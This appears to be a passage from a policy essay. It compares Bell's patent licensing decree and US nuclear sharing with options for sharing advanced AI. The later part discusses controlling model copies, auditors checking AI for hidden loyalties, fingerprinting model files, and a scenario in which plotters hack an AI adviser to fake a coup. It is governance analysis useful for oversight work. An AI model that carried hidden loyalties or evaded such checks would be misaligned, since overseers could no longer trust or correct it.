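Annual citations per patent fell in both groups because old patents attract less interest, but they fell by 0.020 less for Bell. Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year, so the decree raised citations by 17 per cent (0.020/0.115). The effect began a year before the decree because Bell had already proposed the licensing in 1954, and it faded around 1960 as the patents expired.

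Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent. Older and larger companies increased theirs by about 6 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Citations did not rise among the three excluded companies or a fourth that already pooled patents with Bell. This suggests that the free licences caused the rise, since a general boom in Bell's fields would have raised these companies' citations too.

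The extra patents were worth up to $5.8 billion, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). This upper limit assumes that nobody would have made these inventions without the free licences. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the lawsuit helped the commercial semiconductor industry get started.

But the decree had no measurable effect on innovation in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. The version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 reached the same conclusion. Anyone could now make a telephone using Bell's patents, but Bell's telephone companies bought only from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. A second lawsuit led to the break-up of the Bell System in the early 1980s. Over the next eight years, inventors filed about 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's fields than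 expected from the trend in similar fields.

Bell had a large part in choosing the weak remedy. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the company whole. The attorney general then asked Bell to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and Bell offered to license its patents. Forced licensing spread money and ideas to other industries, but Bell kept its power over the telephone network for nearly thirty more years.

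An AI developer with its own chips, cloud service or huge base of users could be in a similar position. A company that had to license its model but controlled most of the computing needed to run it could still decide who competed with it. Forced licensing would help companies in other industries more, such as a small drug company adapting the model for its own research.

Licensing an AI model would also be harder than licensing patents. A patent already describes the invention in public, whereas a developer would have to hand over a secret file that thieves could copy. Bell's free licences covered only its existing patents, and it could charge reasonable royalties on later ones. AI models go out of date within months, so a licensing requirement would have to cover new models too if it were to stay useful. A continuing requirement could discourage investment more than the decree did. Bell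 kept spending on research partly because regulators let it earn a steady return, and AI developers have no such guarantee.

### How the United States shared nuclear technology

Governments have also had to decide how much of a dangerous technology to share with other countries. Britain and Canada helped the United States build the first atomic bombs. Under the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent, so Britain had some power to direct the technology as well as to use it.

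Most members of the US Congress didn't know about the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The act put nuclear technology under government ownership and largely banned sharing it with other countries, including Britain. Passing on secrets to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

While Congress was debating the act, the United States offered to give up its monopoly. Bernard Baruch, its representative, proposed in June 1946 that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect every country, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs only once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed.

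Despite secrecy, the American nuclear monopoly ended just over four years after the first American test. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb, using a design that spies had supplied. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. The United States resumed sharing weapons designs with Britain in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could also build a hydrogen bomb.

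President Eisenhower changed course in December 1953 with his "Atoms for Peace" speech. He proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. Congress loosened the secrecy law the next year. The United States then published much of its reactor research, trained foreign scientists, and supplied small reactors and fuel to dozens of countries. In return, the recipients promised to use the reactors and fuel only for peaceful purposes and usually accepted inspections. The United States kept its weapons designs secret.

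The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. The nuclear powers never gave it much uranium, so its main work became promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checking that countries don't divert material to weapons. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in exchange for help with peaceful technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament but kept their weapons.

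The programme spread medical and scientific uses of nuclear technology, but also knowledge that helped some countries build weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, relying on India's promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium made in that reactor for a nuclear test in 1974, which it called a "peaceful" explosion.

Researchers disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that the link is weaker than people think, because a civilian programme also attracts scrutiny and exposes a country to sanctions. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

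Nuclear material is easier to inspect than AI. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, and a reactor eventually needs more fuel, which the supplier can withhold. A model is a file that someone can copy in secret and use forever. Large collections of chips are more like uranium, because they are expensive and hard to hide, and very few companies make the chips. An AI version of the nuclear bargain would be easier to enforce if countries received access to a model running in inspected data centres rather than the model itself.

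### What countries have proposed and agreed on AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarises a report from GovAI, a research organisation. Countries could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns. Sharing resources would do most to help countries build their own systems, but it would also spread the ability to build dangerous ones. Countries could, for example, share a pool of computers, as European countries share particle physics facilities at CERN. Money gives the recipient the most flexibility but may give it no part in developing the technology.

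*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies build advanced AI together and share it. Users in member countries could reach the model through a central online service, or a licensed organisation in each country could receive a copy and run the service itself. A central service is easier to protect, but whoever runs it can cut a country off. National copies would make members more independent but give thieves more places to steal the model from.

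Access could also be a reward for countries that accept safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals under which countries not leading in AI would receive technology if they join. Under one proposal, certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for controlled transfers of computing, algorithms and data to developing countries, partly modelled on the technology-transfer provisions of world trade law.

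Markets may widen access somewhat without a treaty. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, hundreds of millions of times in total. They also warn that sharing can make recipients dependent, which the supplying government may consider an advantage.

Governments have so far agreed much more on aims and new institutions than on who should get how much. In June 2026 the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, while China offered cheap or free models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China had promoted. *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil and ten African countries among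 the signatories. Delegates at a Shanghai conference that month warned that advanced computing was concentrating in rich economies, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026).

Two declarations followed in November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) affirms a shared interest in AI that is safe and "widely available to all". The second, from a summit in Barbados, urged governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

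At the Barbados summit, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). The regional pools would provide some computing but no say over the leading developers. Competition between American and Chinese suppliers might give a poor country more leverage, provided it could switch between them.

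### The danger of sharing too widely

Wider access also means more people who might do harm. Suppose a single holder of a powerful system has a 20 per cent chance of using it to dominate everyone else, that this chance is inversely proportional to the number of equally strong holders, and that each holder might cause a catastrophe by misusing the system. The table gives the chance of domination or catastrophe for two levels of danger. All the inputs are invented.

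| Number of holders | If each has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe | If each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 6% | 4% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 200 | 63% | 2% |

A single holder is a bad choice in both columns. With the more dangerous system, the risk is lowest with about half a dozen holders, and 200 holders are much worse than one. With the safer system, 200 are far better than one. The best number therefore depends on what the system can do. It also depends on who the holders are, because vetting can lower each one's chance of causing harm, and on whether some use the system to defend everyone else.

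Sharing may also weaken the control that made the system safe. A developer that runs every copy can stop them all when it finds a fault. If 20 organisations hold copies, all 20 have to stop theirs, and each needs security good enough to prevent theft.

Wider access can also intensify competition between developers. Cotra points out that keeping several companies at the same level tightens the race and leaves them less time for safety work. A developer with a six-month lead could spend three months testing its model and still release first. If a law made it sell access to every model it used, rivals could learn from the models' answers and cut the lead to one month. Three months of testing would then put the developer behind. However, Clare and colleagues suggest that sharing between countries could ease a race, because a country has less reason to rush if it would get the technology even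 after losing.

### Sharing different abilities with different people

Davidson and colleagues recommend deciding who gets access separately for each ability.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political strategy and general advice | The public, where this is safe; otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Finding software flaws | The people who protect critical systems first, and others later |
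| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
| Weapons research | A small number of people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

One model may have all these abilities, so the developer would have to train it to refuse some requests from some customers. This is difficult when the requests involve software flaws, because defenders and attackers both begin by asking the model to find them.

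Giving defenders early access avoids this problem temporarily. Anthropic did this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, whose partners include Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws and defenders can fix 50 a week. They would need 20 weeks, or nearly five months, to fix them all before the public gets the model. Downloadable models take about that long to catch up in cyber capabilities, so the defenders might just finish in time.

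Early access protects software but doesn't reduce the developer's power. Anthropic decided which organisations could join Glasswing, and a hospital without access had to wait for others to fix its software. A public body could choose who gets access instead, though its officials might favour their allies.

Buying from several independent suppliers does more to limit a developer's power over the government. One company's AI can check another's for hidden loyalties, and the government can drop a supplier that makes threats. But signing several contracts is not enough if most people still rely on one system. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, an army has several AI advisers, but most officers use the best one. Plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has already succeeded. The same danger arises if several suppliers build their products with one developer's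 AI. The government would have to divide important work between independent systems, even when one was better, and it would need more than one good system to choose from.

Outside auditors can inspect a system without spreading its dangerous abilities to the public. The Marks experiment suggests that they need the training data as well as a chance to ask questions. They also need to know that the model in use is the one they examined. Davidson and colleagues propose taking a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from the whole file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.

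Auditors' findings can be dangerous too, because advice that makes a system safer can also help someone build a more powerful one. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American government institutes that test AI should tell their counterparts abroad. Because of this risk, it separates what they should readily share from what needs more thought and what they should probably keep to themselves.

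An audit of the model alone won't reveal what executives ask it to do. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to report who uses their systems internally, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Where publishing this would be dangerous, the reports would go instead to several trusted groups, including legislators from all the major parties. An executive could still ask for a plan to outmanoeuvre a regulator, but legislators, who can hold hearings and change the law, would have a chance to find out.
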